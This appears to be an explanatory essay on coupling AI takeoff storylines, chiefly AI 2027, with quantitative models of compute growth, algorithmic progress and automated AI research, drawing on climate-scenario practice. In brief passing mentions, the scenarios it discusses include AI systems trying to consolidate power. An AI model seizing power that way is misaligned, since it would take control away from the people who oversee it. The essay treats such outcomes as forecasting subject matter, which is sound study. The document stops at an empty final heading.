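# Coupling AI takeoff scenarios with models of compute and economic growth

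## What a takeoff story and a forecasting model each say about AI

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are mainly stories or quantitative models. The stories follow AI companies, governments and AI systems through a dated sequence of events. The models are sets of equations for how much computing power AI developers will have, how quickly their methods will improve and how the wider economy will respond. Many forecasts of both kinds are about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. A storyline is a written account of such a future, and a scenario is a storyline with numbers attached. Coupling a storyline to a model means making them share quantities, so that a new date or growth rate in one forces a change in the other.

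The best-known takeoff scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. By March 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI that can take over its coding. The company uses that AI for its own research and in December reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the story, China also steals one of OpenBrain's models, an employee leaks a memo about warning signs, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story has two endings, one for each outcome of the vote.

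### How the authors put AI 2027 together

The AI Futures Project's *Research* page lists five supplements to the story, which forecast computing power, when a superhuman coder arrives, takeoff, the goals AIs end up with, and how well companies protect their secrets. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland said the team did much of the computing-power forecast early and carried its numbers more or less straight into the text. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. By then, moving events to 2028 or 2029, or making takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have taken a great deal of rewriting, so the team changed little. The takeoff forecast did help set the spacing between milestones, but otherwise, Lifland said, the two forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning.

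The order of work supports this. Lifland wrote a first version in early 2024. The AI Futures Project then drafted the story period by period up to an ending, scrapped it and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. One of the two methods in the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* extends a trend in the length of tasks that AIs can complete. The testing organisation METR published that trend after Lifland wrote the first version.

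The forecast that did carry over into the story is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). It projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027 and that the leading company's share of it would grow 1.5-fold a year, which together give that company about 3.4 times as much computing power each year. Dean used this projection to derive a series of training runs, and the story uses the resulting figure of 4×10^27 arithmetic operations for OpenBrain's model Agent-1. The story also shaped parts of the forecast. Dean describes the estimates of chip production and ownership as largely independent of the story, but the later estimates, such as how OpenBrain divides its chips between training and research, as far more dependent on it.

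Copying figures by hand also leaves discrepancies. In the panel beside the story, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, while in Dean's table the leading company earns $45 billion. The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. A reader of the announcement quoted a footnote that takes world economic growth from "our economic model" and puts it at "200x orders of magnitude", apparently a mistake for a factor of 200.

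For takeoff the join is weaker. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, set their model's dates beside the story's:

| Milestone | Model's median date (80% range) | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human at the coding in AI research, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all of AI research | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
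| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence: vastly better at every cognitive task | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

The four-month gap in the last row is trivial compared with a range that runs past 2100. The first row matters more, because Kokotajlo and Lifland took March 2027 from the story as the takeoff model's starting date. The model is therefore no evidence for that date. They also assumed that training compute doesn't grow after March 2027, whereas Dean has OpenBrain use another 10^28 operations on each of two further models by the end of the year. More compute would presumably make the model's dates earlier, perhaps closer to the story's December, but estimating by how much would require joining the two forecasts and running them.

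The clearest sign that the story and the forecasting model were not coupled is that the story kept its dates after work on the model changed its lead author's forecast. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work) from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, two months before the story was published. His main reason was an argument that Lifland and a co-author were developing for the timelines forecast. In a coupled scenario, this change would have altered the plot. A takeoff in 2028 would fall in an American presidential election year, and one in 2029 would happen under a newly inaugurated president. OpenBrain would have more chips, its rivals would have had longer to catch up, and the theft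 of its model would need a new date and perhaps a new motive.

### What each form supplies

A storyline supplies actors, their decisions and the order of events. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leadership has to choose between stealing Agent-1 at once and waiting for a better model, knowing that OpenBrain will detect the first theft and tighten its security. Equations for chip growth don't include that choice, but it helps determine how far China lags a year later, and so how many months OpenBrain can spend on safety. Writing events out in order forces authors to notice such dependencies. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a good ending that did not rely on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. That failure is some evidence about the politics, though it may reflect the limits of the team's imagination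 just as much.

A model supplies rates, such as Dean's growth figures, as well as limits and ranges of uncertainty. In the same supplement, Dean expects the supply of silicon wafers to limit growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, down from 1.65-fold. The table above gives an 80 percent interval of more than seventy years for superintelligence, whereas a story can give only one date.

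A single story can also include too few surprises, a less obvious weakness that Lifland raised himself. Suppose that each month has a 3 percent chance of some wild event. An author who always writes down the most likely outcome for each month will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52 percent. A model that draws thousands of random runs does not have this problem. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably had too few surprises.

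The scenario relies less on modelling as it goes on. For 2025 and 2026, the AI Futures Project relied heavily on straight-line extrapolation of compute, algorithms and test scores. In the scenario's 2027, AI starts to accelerate its own development, and progress departs from those straight lines. The group's tabletop exercise starts from April 2027 in the scenario because, according to its *About Us* page, that is the last point that feels close to a robust prediction. After that, governments may do drastic things that trend lines are little help in predicting.

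### The vocabulary of the models

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, counted in arithmetic operations or in chips. *AI 2027* estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 operations. Algorithmic progress means better methods for turning compute into ability, such as a way to train an equally good model with half the operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so a run with four times the operations and methods three times as efficient counts as a twelvefold increase. This definition requires some measure of ability to judge whether two models are equally good. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty, and also that a single number for training compute fits current systems less and less well.

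"Takeoff" refers to both a period and its speed. Going from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months in the story and a median of thirteen months in the model.

A parameter is a number, or a range of numbers, that a modeller must set before running the model. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder speeds up progress in AI software by a factor of 5. They guess that human researchers alone would most likely need about four years to get from that coder to a superhuman AI researcher. At a constant fivefold speed, this would take about ten months. The model's median is about four months, because the speedup rises towards 25 along the way and because they allow a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

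Economists call a number exogenous if the modeller sets it and endogenous if the model computes it. The AI Futures Project has treated coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, both ways. Both figures are for the point where the company would rather lose all those engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo sets the uplift by hand at 20 in a simple three-parameter model, while the group's full model computes it from its other parts, giving 32 in the median case. The difference matters for coupling because a storyteller can replace an exogenous input and run the model again, but overwriting a computed result breaks the equations that produced it.

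The median date for an event is the one by which it has a 50 percent chance of having happened, and the mode is the most likely date. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was roughly its authors' modal year for AGI, while Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The medians were later because AGI might arrive decades after the most likely year, but only a little before it. Several newspapers then compared the old mode with newer medians, which made the shift to later dates look larger than it was, and the AI Futures Project complained about this.

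A scenario that places each milestone at its median date can also misstate the speed of takeoff. Lifland told AXRP that his median was 2032 for full automation of coding and 2035 for AGI, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. A scenario built on those two dates would put three years between the milestones, more than twice his median for the gap.

An integrated assessment model joins an economy to a physical or technical system. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is one for AI. In it, investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output is reinvested in AI. The model computes investment itself, which closes the loop. A single benevolent planner chooses all investment to maximise the value of consumption over time, so Epoch AI doesn't have to guess how AI markets will work. This simplification leaves *GATE*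 with no counterpart to OpenBrain and its rivals in *AI 2027*. Economists already cite the two forms together, though this does not couple them. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, lists both *GATE* and *AI 2027* as benchmarks for its most extreme scenario, in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030.

### The climate precedent and its limits

Climate research is the closest precedent, because climate researchers have paired storylines with integrated assessment models since the 1990s, in public and under criticism. They needed both because future emissions depend on politics, population and technology, while climate models require numerical inputs. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), describes the two main sets. The first, the SRES scenarios, is named after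 the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) and rests on four storylines. The second consists of the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which researchers developed between 2005 and 2010 as numerical inputs for climate models, and the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) of 2010 to 2016, which combine narratives with figures for population and economic growth. Users of an earlier set kept treating one high-emission scenario as the baseline, despite explicit advice to use the full range, much as newspapers focused on the year 2027.

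The comparison is weak in two ways, and the first is speed. The SSPs took about six years to develop, but AI changes within months. The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts roughly every quarter, and it cites surveys in which Anthropic's staff put their coding uplift at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4. The staff probably overestimate, as the group notes, but even a much smaller change would soon make a scenario out of date. A coupling method for AI therefore has to be easy enough to repeat. *AI 2027* kept its dates because changing them would have taken too much work.

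The second, more fundamental weakness is that no known law connects effective compute to what an AI can do. Effective compute has a place in AI models similar to that of greenhouse gases in climate models, but physics connects greenhouse gases to warming, with an uncertainty that measurements can narrow. *GATE* connects compute to capability with a simple rule for automating a fixed set of tasks, which Epoch AI lists among the model's limitations. Kokotajlo and Lifland had to estimate how long human researchers without AI help would need for the last step in the table, from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence. Their median is 95 years, and their 80 percent range runs from 2.4 years to a million. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with other intuitions could fit the past data equally well but conclude that AIs would first handle tasks of any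 length in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland answered that this problem was unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that they can agree on how to extrapolate.

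## Which comes first: the story, the model or both at once

By the time the timelines and takeoff forecasts for *AI 2027* were ready, the story was too far along to change its dates. Teams tend to fit later work around whatever they finish first. Climate researchers have tried three orders of work. Writers can produce storylines first and hand them to modellers, as the IPCC did for SRES. Writers and modellers can work in parallel from a few agreed numbers and combine their results later, which was the plan for the RCPs and SSPs. Or modellers can run a model thousands of times and then write storylines about the runs that matter most.

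### Story first

The usual procedure for starting from a story is called "story and simulation". Joseph Alcamo, in *Scenarios as tools for international environmental assessments* (2001), set it out in ten steps:

1. The organisers set up a small scenario team and a wider scenario panel.
2. The team proposes goals and an outline.
3. The panel revises the outline and drafts "zero-order" storylines.
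4. The team puts figures on the driving forces in each draft, such as population and economic growth.
5. Modellers use those figures to calculate the indicators of interest, such as emissions or water use.
6. The modellers report back, and the panel revises the storylines.
7. Everyone repeats steps 4 to 6 as often as necessary.
8. The team sends the drafts out for general review.
9. The team and the panel revise them again.
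10. The team publishes the result.

Steps 6 and 7 couple the story to the model. A team that stops after step 5 has only illustrated its story with numbers. *AI 2027* is roughly that kind of story-first scenario.

The main argument for writing the story first is that people who can't build models can still shape the result. Mallampalli, Mavrommati and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for translating narrative scenarios into quantitative assessments of land use change*, point out that quantitative scenarios often require information so technical that only scientists can take part. They also found that "story and simulation" is the most common way to combine narrative and quantitative scenarios.

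SRES, one of Alcamo's five examples, shows what the procedure involves on a large scale. The IPCC appointed a writing team in January 1997, which by the IPCC's count had more than 50 members from 18 countries. According to the IPCC's *SRES Approach and Process*, the whole team worked on the four storylines and had essentially finished them a year later. The storylines differ in whether the world leans towards economic or environmental goals, and in whether its regions converge or go their own way. The team then gave each storyline two numerical targets to guide the modellers, which the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* lists:

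| Storyline | The world it describes | Population in 2100 | World GDP in 2100 (1990 US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Very rapid growth, converging regions | 7 billion | 550 trillion |
| A2 | Self-reliant regions, slow and uneven growth | 15 billion | 250 trillion |
| B1 | Converging regions, services and clean technology | 7 billion | 350 trillion |
| B2 | Local solutions, intermediate growth | 10 billion | 250 trillion |

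The SRES team chose four storylines. It wanted an even number so that nobody could treat the middle one as the most likely, and more than two to show that the future depends on many things, but it thought that more than four would be too complicated. It also decided at the outset to leave out surprises and disasters, a gap that Lifland later noticed in *AI 2027* too.

Six modelling groups from Europe, North America and Japan volunteered to quantify the storylines and produced 40 scenarios. Scenarios that share a storyline form a "family". Emissions vary widely within a family because the groups made different assumptions about fossil-fuel reserves, energy efficiency and renewable energy. Since all 40 scenarios are based on just four storylines, they are not independent views of the future.

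Climate modellers could not run all 40 scenarios, so the team picked one "marker" scenario for each family. One modelling group had main responsibility for each storyline, and its run became the marker. The team considered how well the first runs reflected the storylines and what range of emissions the markers would cover together. It also wanted each marker to come from a different model. The markers are therefore not averages of their families, but they received the closest scrutiny, and other groups tried to reproduce them with their own models.

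Even with this much care, a storyline and its numbers could fail to match. *Climate and socio-economic scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (Van Vuuren and Carter, 2013) notes that the B2 storyline is about environmental and social concerns at the regional level, but that the modellers used medium projections for every variable. Its comparison with other scenario sets therefore lists B2 twice, under "regional sustainability" for its story and under "business as usual" for its numbers.

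The bigger drawback was how long the process took. The team posted the markers in June 1998 and took comments until January 1999, and the IPCC approved the scenarios on 15 March 2000. That was too late for the climate modellers preparing the IPCC's 2001 assessment. The IPCC's *Working Group I* report for that assessment explains that they used draft markers instead, and that most groups had the time and computing power for only A2 and B2. Switching from draft to final figures changed the projected warming to 2100 by almost 20 percent for B1, but hardly changed it for the other three markers.

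Researchers who study the effects of climate change came last in the sequence. A fuller set of their SRES-based studies reached an IPCC assessment only in 2007, ten years after the work began. That assessment also covered results from a new generation of climate models, so its impact studies did not match its climate projections.

### Story and model in parallel

In 2006 the IPCC decided to stop commissioning scenarios and leave them to the research community. *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (Moss, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) sets out the researchers' plan for dealing with the long queue. The plan depends on radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere, measured in watts per square metre. A climate model takes changes in greenhouse gases, other pollutants and land use as inputs, but not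 the politics or technologies that caused them, and many different societies could arrive at the same forcing. Climate modellers could therefore start from a few fixed pathways while other researchers worked out what kinds of society might lead to them.

The fixed pathways are the RCPs. At a meeting in September 2007 and in the reviews that followed, researchers considered 324 published scenarios, found 32 that met their criteria and had usable data, and chose four. The numbers in the names RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5 are the approximate forcing in watts per square metre. Forcing in RCP8.5 exceeds 8.5 in 2100. The set has an even number of pathways for the same reason as in SRES.

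The timetable ran from 2008 to 2013. The RCPs came out in 2009, and climate modellers were to run them while integrated assessment modellers developed new socioeconomic and emissions scenarios. Everyone would then combine the results in time for the IPCC's fifth assessment, due in 2013 and 2014.

A matrix joins the two halves, with forcing levels along one side and the SSPs along the other. Van Vuuren and Carter describe each cell as pairing a level of forcing in 2100 with a kind of society that could plausibly produce it. The basic SSPs assume no new climate policy, so most lead to high forcing, and researchers have to add policies to reach the cells with low forcing. A user can compare the same warming in a rich, cooperative world and in a poor, divided one, which was hard to do with SRES because each storyline came with its own emissions.

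The RCPs alone can't support comparisons of that kind because each comes from a different model with its own assumptions about society and technology. Moss and colleagues warned that, for this reason, the difference between RCP8.5 and the other pathways doesn't measure what climate policy would achieve.

The climate half of the plan went well, but the socioeconomic half fell behind. The IAMC's *SSPs* (2012), a set of slides from the consortium of integrated assessment modellers, lists a first workshop in February 2010, further meetings in Berlin that November and in South Korea in July 2011, and a draft of the framework in August 2011. When van Vuuren and Carter finished their article in September 2013, the storylines and the figures for population, urbanisation and economic growth had only just become available. Nobody had yet used integrated assessment models to work out the corresponding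 emissions and land use. In July 2014 the research institute IIASA (2014) announced that researchers could now combine the RCPs with the SSPs, but by then all three IPCC working groups had finished their volumes.

So the fifth assessment had concentration pathways and climate projections, but not the shared set of socioeconomic scenarios that had been planned to go with them. The working group on cutting emissions received more than 1,000 new scenarios without that shared set. After a meeting of 91 experts in May 2015, the IPCC (2016) concluded that its absence had made closer integration of the different fields impossible at the time. The volumes on warming, damage and emission cuts could not all describe the same future world. Some researchers used older scenarios instead. Van Vuuren and Carter offered them a conversion table in which, for example, the A2 world of SRES stands in for RCP8.5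 combined with SSP3. They found no close SRES equivalent for SSP4, a highly unequal world that can cut emissions easily but adapts badly.

One reason for the delay is that Moss and colleagues' plan specified in detail how to select the RCPs, but left open how researchers would produce the new socioeconomic scenarios and who would coordinate them. Working in parallel spared the climate modellers a wait of several years, but the wait came later, when the climate and socioeconomic work had to be combined and nobody was clearly responsible for getting that done.

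To do the same, AI forecasters would need a quantity that plays the part of radiative forcing, and training compute is the obvious candidate. A group could fix four compute paths to 2030, and then economists could model growth along each path while writers worked out which companies and governments would produce that path. This should work while compute depends mostly on chip factories and data centres that companies have already planned. It becomes doubtful once AI earns enough to pay for much more compute, or designs better chips, because the path then depends on what happens in the story. The SSP developers could set such feedback aside at first because the climate responds over decades, but in a takeoff story the feedback may take only months. The compute forecast for *AI 2027* was partly a parallel effort of this sort, and *AI 2040*, which takes its growth figures from an economic model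 by the same group, seems to go further in that direction.

### Model first

Starting from the model removes the need to guess in advance which futures deserve a story. In a method called scenario discovery, modellers give each uncertain input a range and run the model thousands of times with different combinations. They then define an outcome that matters to somebody, such as a reservoir running low, and mark every run in which it occurs. An algorithm looks for a simple description of the inputs those runs have in common, and that description becomes the core of a storyline.

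In an invented example, a team runs a takeoff model 10,000 times, and in 1,500 of the runs AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in under six months. The algorithm finds that 1,400 runs combine fast-growing compute with research that depends little on slow experiments, and that 1,200 of these have the fast takeoff. This combination covers 80 percent of the fast runs (1,200 of 1,500), and about 86 percent of the runs that have it are fast (1,200 of 1,400). The team's fast-takeoff story therefore has to be about these two conditions. The other 300 fast runs happen for other reasons, one of which might deserve a second story.

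*Multi-actor, multi-impact scenario discovery* applies the approach to decade-long droughts in the Upper Colorado River Basin. It argues that planners who choose a handful of scenarios beforehand can miss extremes and harm to particular groups. An overall measure of success can hide the same things, so the method sorts the runs by their effects on many water users and on the basin's obligation to send water to downstream states, then selects drought storylines from them.

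Julie Rozenberg and colleagues proposed in 2014 to build the SSPs in a similar way. The SSPs differ in how hard it would be for a society to cut its emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate. Rozenberg's group varied the likely causes of both difficulties in a model of energy and the economy, sorted the runs by difficulty, and looked for the causes that best explained where each run fell. The storyline for each SSP would then start from causes that mattered in the model.

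The weakness of scenario discovery is that it can only find events the equations include, so no number of runs will produce the theft of an AI model if the equations leave theft out. It also yields ranges of inputs, and someone still has to invent the people and decisions that would lead to those inputs. Epoch AI's *GATE* and Anthropic's economic scenarios also start from the economics rather than a plot.

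### How the Centre for Future Generations built its AI scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published an unusually full account of how it made a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It drew on four examples: the SSPs, a study of military technology by the research organisation RAND, the oil company Shell's energy scenarios, and *What 2026 looks like*, a story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The Centre followed the SSPs in pairing narratives with figures and in starting with a catalogue of the forces that could shape the future.

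The Centre's catalogue had 25 entries. The Centre set aside those that mainly act through other entries, such as a global recession, and those that mainly follow from them, such as job losses. It turned each of the remaining nine into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed on binding limits to AI development.

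Nine yes-or-no questions have 2^9, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team went through pairs and triplets of answers and excluded combinations it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it excluded an arms race between the US and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would then be unlikely to treat AI as a security priority. The four exclusions in the Centre's account would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team grouped these into about ten types by discussion, so most of the narrowing depends on judgements that an outsider can't repeat. One of the four exclusions also seems to have an answer reversed. The team says it left out powerful open models *without* large-scale misuse, but the combination it lists is open models with inadequate guardrails.

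This resembles scenario discovery without a model, with the 512 combinations in place of model runs and the team's judgment of what is plausible in place of equations.

After that, the team followed the story-first order. It drafted each scenario year by year and sent the drafts to 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland but nobody working directly for an AI company. The team then changed the plots in response to both the reviews and the news. For example, the arms race scenario had ended in open conflict, and after the reviewers' comments the team added a second ending in which the rivalry continues. It also rewrote one ending of its takeoff scenario after strong Chinese open models appeared. The published set, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. They differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete.

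The team based its numbers on the stories. Training compute initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the scenario where AI reaches a plateau and 3.5-fold in the takeoff scenario, and growth slows over time in all five scenarios. The team then adjusted the curves to fit the plot, so that compute growth drops when China invades Taiwan and rises when AI systems try to consolidate power. Outside estimates, including Dean's compute forecast, serve as upper limits. Apart from those limits, figures made this way can't show that a story is wrong, because they are derived entirely from it. In Alcamo's terms, the Centre reached step 4 but did not run the simulation.

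The Centre mentions a comparison that shows what a check could have caught. Its second set of figures gives AI systems' scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research tasks. The takeoff scenario, the fastest of the five, has a score of 1.21 for the end of 2025, the same as the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus. On this measure, a set of scenarios meant to span the possibilities included nothing faster than the median forecast. A team following story and simulation would have taken this result back to the panel and asked whether the set needed a faster story.

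### Choosing an order

The first comparison is between how long a full round of work takes, from the first draft until the story has been changed to fit the numbers, and how long the inputs stay current. SRES could be slow because population and energy systems change slowly, but Moss and colleagues still wanted to replace it, partly because it lacked nearly a decade of new data. The Centre for Future Generations needed eight months, in a field where it estimates that projections can change substantially in one or two.

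If a round of work on the story and the model takes longer than the inputs stay current, as it now does for most work on takeoff, the model should come first. Rerunning a model usually takes far less time than rewriting a long story, so the authors can update the runs, check whether the ones chosen for the stories still represent anything important, and rewrite only the passages that need to change. The stories should also be short enough to rewrite before the next update.

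A story should come first when the main question is about something that no available model includes, such as a treaty or a theft. It then helps to settle two or three numbers for each storyline, as SRES did, before anyone writes a scene. For takeoff, these might be the leading company's compute and the date of the first automated coder. The schedule also needs time to revise the text against the numbers at least once, since teams drop this step when they run late.

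Developing the story and the model in parallel suits large projects with separate teams, if the teams can agree on a quantity that neither will change before the two parts are joined. Before either team starts, they should name the person responsible for joining the parts and set a date for it.

The audience matters most when there is enough time to choose which comes first. SRES spent part of its four years winning the research community's acceptance, and officials who have to act on a scenario may likewise want to help set its assumptions, which favours starting with their stories. For analysts who want to know when a plan would fail, searching through model runs works better. A team with three months and an audience of officials could do some of both. It could spend the first two weeks running an existing takeoff model and picking four contrasting runs, then use the remaining time to work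 with the officials to establish who would have to do what for each run to come true.

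## Models of compute, algorithmic progress and automated AI research

A team that starts from model runs needs a takeoff model. The main ones share a feedback loop in which researchers make AI software more efficient, better software gets more out of each unit of training compute, and the resulting AI, which is more capable, does part of the research. The models differ in how strong each link is, and modest differences can shift the date of a milestone by years.

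### The shared core

Three equations describe the loop in its simplest form:

E = C × S

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

R = a × E^m

C is training compute, S is software efficiency (how much performance a model gets from each arithmetic operation, relative to some starting date), and E is effective compute. R is research effort, and the constant a only sets its units. The third equation holds once AI does all the research. Until then, R also depends on human researchers and how much AI helps them.

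The parameter β measures how much harder improvements become to find. Dividing the second equation by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, R/S^β, which falls as S rises unless effort keeps up. Suppose a company's research effort is growing steadily and the company then permanently doubles it. Software efficiency at first grows twice as fast. As the easier ideas run out, growth falls back to its old rate, and the software ends up 2^(1/β) times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. If β is 0.315, as in the median case of the AI Futures Model described below, that is about nine times.

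The parameter m measures how much a more capable AI adds to research. Doubling effective compute multiplies research effort by 2^m. With training compute fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency S is proportional to S^(m−β), so progress speeds up if m is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* expresses the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r equals m/β in this model. The value of r is lower if ideas quickly become harder to find, or if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

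Each successive doubling of research effort takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 2, this factor is 0.71, so if the first doubling takes six months, all later doublings, however many, would fit into the following 15 months. Doubling can't continue forever, so in Forethought's model the returns to research fall as software approaches its limits. If r is below 1, progress from the loop alone gradually slows, but growth in training compute can still improve capabilities.

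Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) put this loop inside a model of the economy. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes capital, labour, effective compute and a level of automation as inputs, and the outputs determine how much capital, compute and automation the next time step starts with. Davidson estimated the compute needed for AGI from comparisons with the human brain, then estimated how much more effective compute it takes to automate all tasks than to automate a fifth of them. His settings gave AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives a median AGI date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE* takes a similar approach to the compute requirement.

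### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its own model on 30 December 2025. It uses a trend in AI capabilities instead of the comparison with the brain, and it covers only software research. Training compute, experiment compute and the number of human researchers follow series set in advance, so higher AI revenue during a run does not lead to extra chip purchases. The same equations apply throughout a run, which the AI Futures Project divides into three stages.

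The first stage ends with the automated coder. To forecast when it arrives, the modellers start from METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. They extrapolate the time horizon as a function of effective compute and choose the length at which AI could replace a company's coders. They also choose whether each doubling of the time horizon is as hard as the last or easier. Kokotajlo assumes that doublings get easier, partly because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would need an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. With his December 2025 parameters, the automated coder arrives in 2029. If each doubling is instead as hard as the last, with everything else the same, it arrives in 2034.

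Before that point, AI already does some of the coding. The share of coding tasks it can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and the tasks that remain hold back the rest, because the model gives coding tasks an elasticity of substitution of only a third. Research effort then comes from

R = T × [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, L is coding labour raised to the power 0.5, and α sets their relative weight. Quadrupling the coders therefore only doubles L. The median ρ is −0.155, an elasticity of about 0.87 between labour and compute, so coding labour without limit would still leave research waiting for experiments. How long it would wait is anyone's guess: the AI Futures Project's 90 percent range for the speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201.

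The remaining factor, T, is research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. It dominates the second stage, which runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher. In the model, a human researcher at the 99.9th percentile of taste gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI taste rises by a fixed number of human standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and AIs replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs. The company's average taste hardly changes while AIs replace only its weakest researchers, then rises quickly once everyone relies on the AIs' judgement. Little evidence supports extending this scale far past the best humans. On this scale, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about fifty times the median researcher's taste, and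 nobody knows whether research ideas that good exist.

In the third stage, from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, AI does all the research. To test whether successive doublings then get faster, the AI Futures Project isolates the effect of taste by holding coding labour and compute fixed. m then becomes the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of effective compute, and acceleration again requires m to exceed β. With Lifland's median parameters, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the one before. In the *AI 2027* takeoff model, each took roughly 0.7 times as long as the one before. But 38 percent of Lifland's simulations accelerate from taste alone, and 17 percent do so at least as strongly as the older model.

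Lifland's median is close enough to the threshold for small revisions to matter. In August 2026, he raised his estimate of how fast AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 and the advantage of top researchers from 3.7 to 4. If nothing else changed, m would rise to about 0.29, and each doubling would take only 7 percent longer than the last. With the same β, Kokotajlo's estimate of 3 for the rate of improvement would push m above the threshold and make each doubling about a tenth shorter than the last, so forecasters can predict different kinds of takeoff even if they agree on nearly everything else.

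The model's most useful feature for coupling is that earlier takeoffs tend to be faster. Among the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 percent have doublings that shorten faster than in the median *AI 2027* takeoff model, about twice the share among all runs. A scenario that combines an early date for the coder with a takeoff speed drawn from all runs will therefore tend to have too slow a takeoff. Later takeoffs tend to be slower, mainly because the modellers expect compute to grow more slowly by then. In one test on the model's website, takeoff speed depended on how long the automated coder was delayed and hardly at all on why. Two different changes each delayed it to around the start of 2040, and superintelligence followed about four years and two months later in both cases.

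The published forecasts also include adjustments to the model's output. In December, Lifland moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. He adjusted takeoff to be faster. His parameters gave a 43 percent chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within three years, which he raised to 60 percent because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A story that cites "the model's date" needs to make clear whether that date is the model's output or the adjusted forecast.

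### Why the superhuman coder moved back five years

With Lifland's median parameters, the main timelines model for *AI 2027* put the superhuman coder in January 2027, if each doubling of task length was easier than the last. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the difference as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the trend in task length | 1 year |
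| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | 1 year |

Two flaws in the old timelines model explain the second row. The model left out diminishing returns, so when AI doubled the pace of research, the growth rate of software efficiency doubled permanently instead of falling back as it does in the example above. The model also overestimated how much AIs partway to a superhuman coder would speed up research, and about half of that overestimate came from a coding error.

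Most of the five years came from the AI Futures Project correcting or extending its equations. New data accounted for little of the change, with about 0.6 years coming from slower growth in the tasks AIs could complete with 80 percent reliability. The last two rows are different for anyone writing a story, because they cover inputs that characters can control. A government might commandeer data centres, for example, or a company might move chips from experiments to customers.

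### The revisions of 2026

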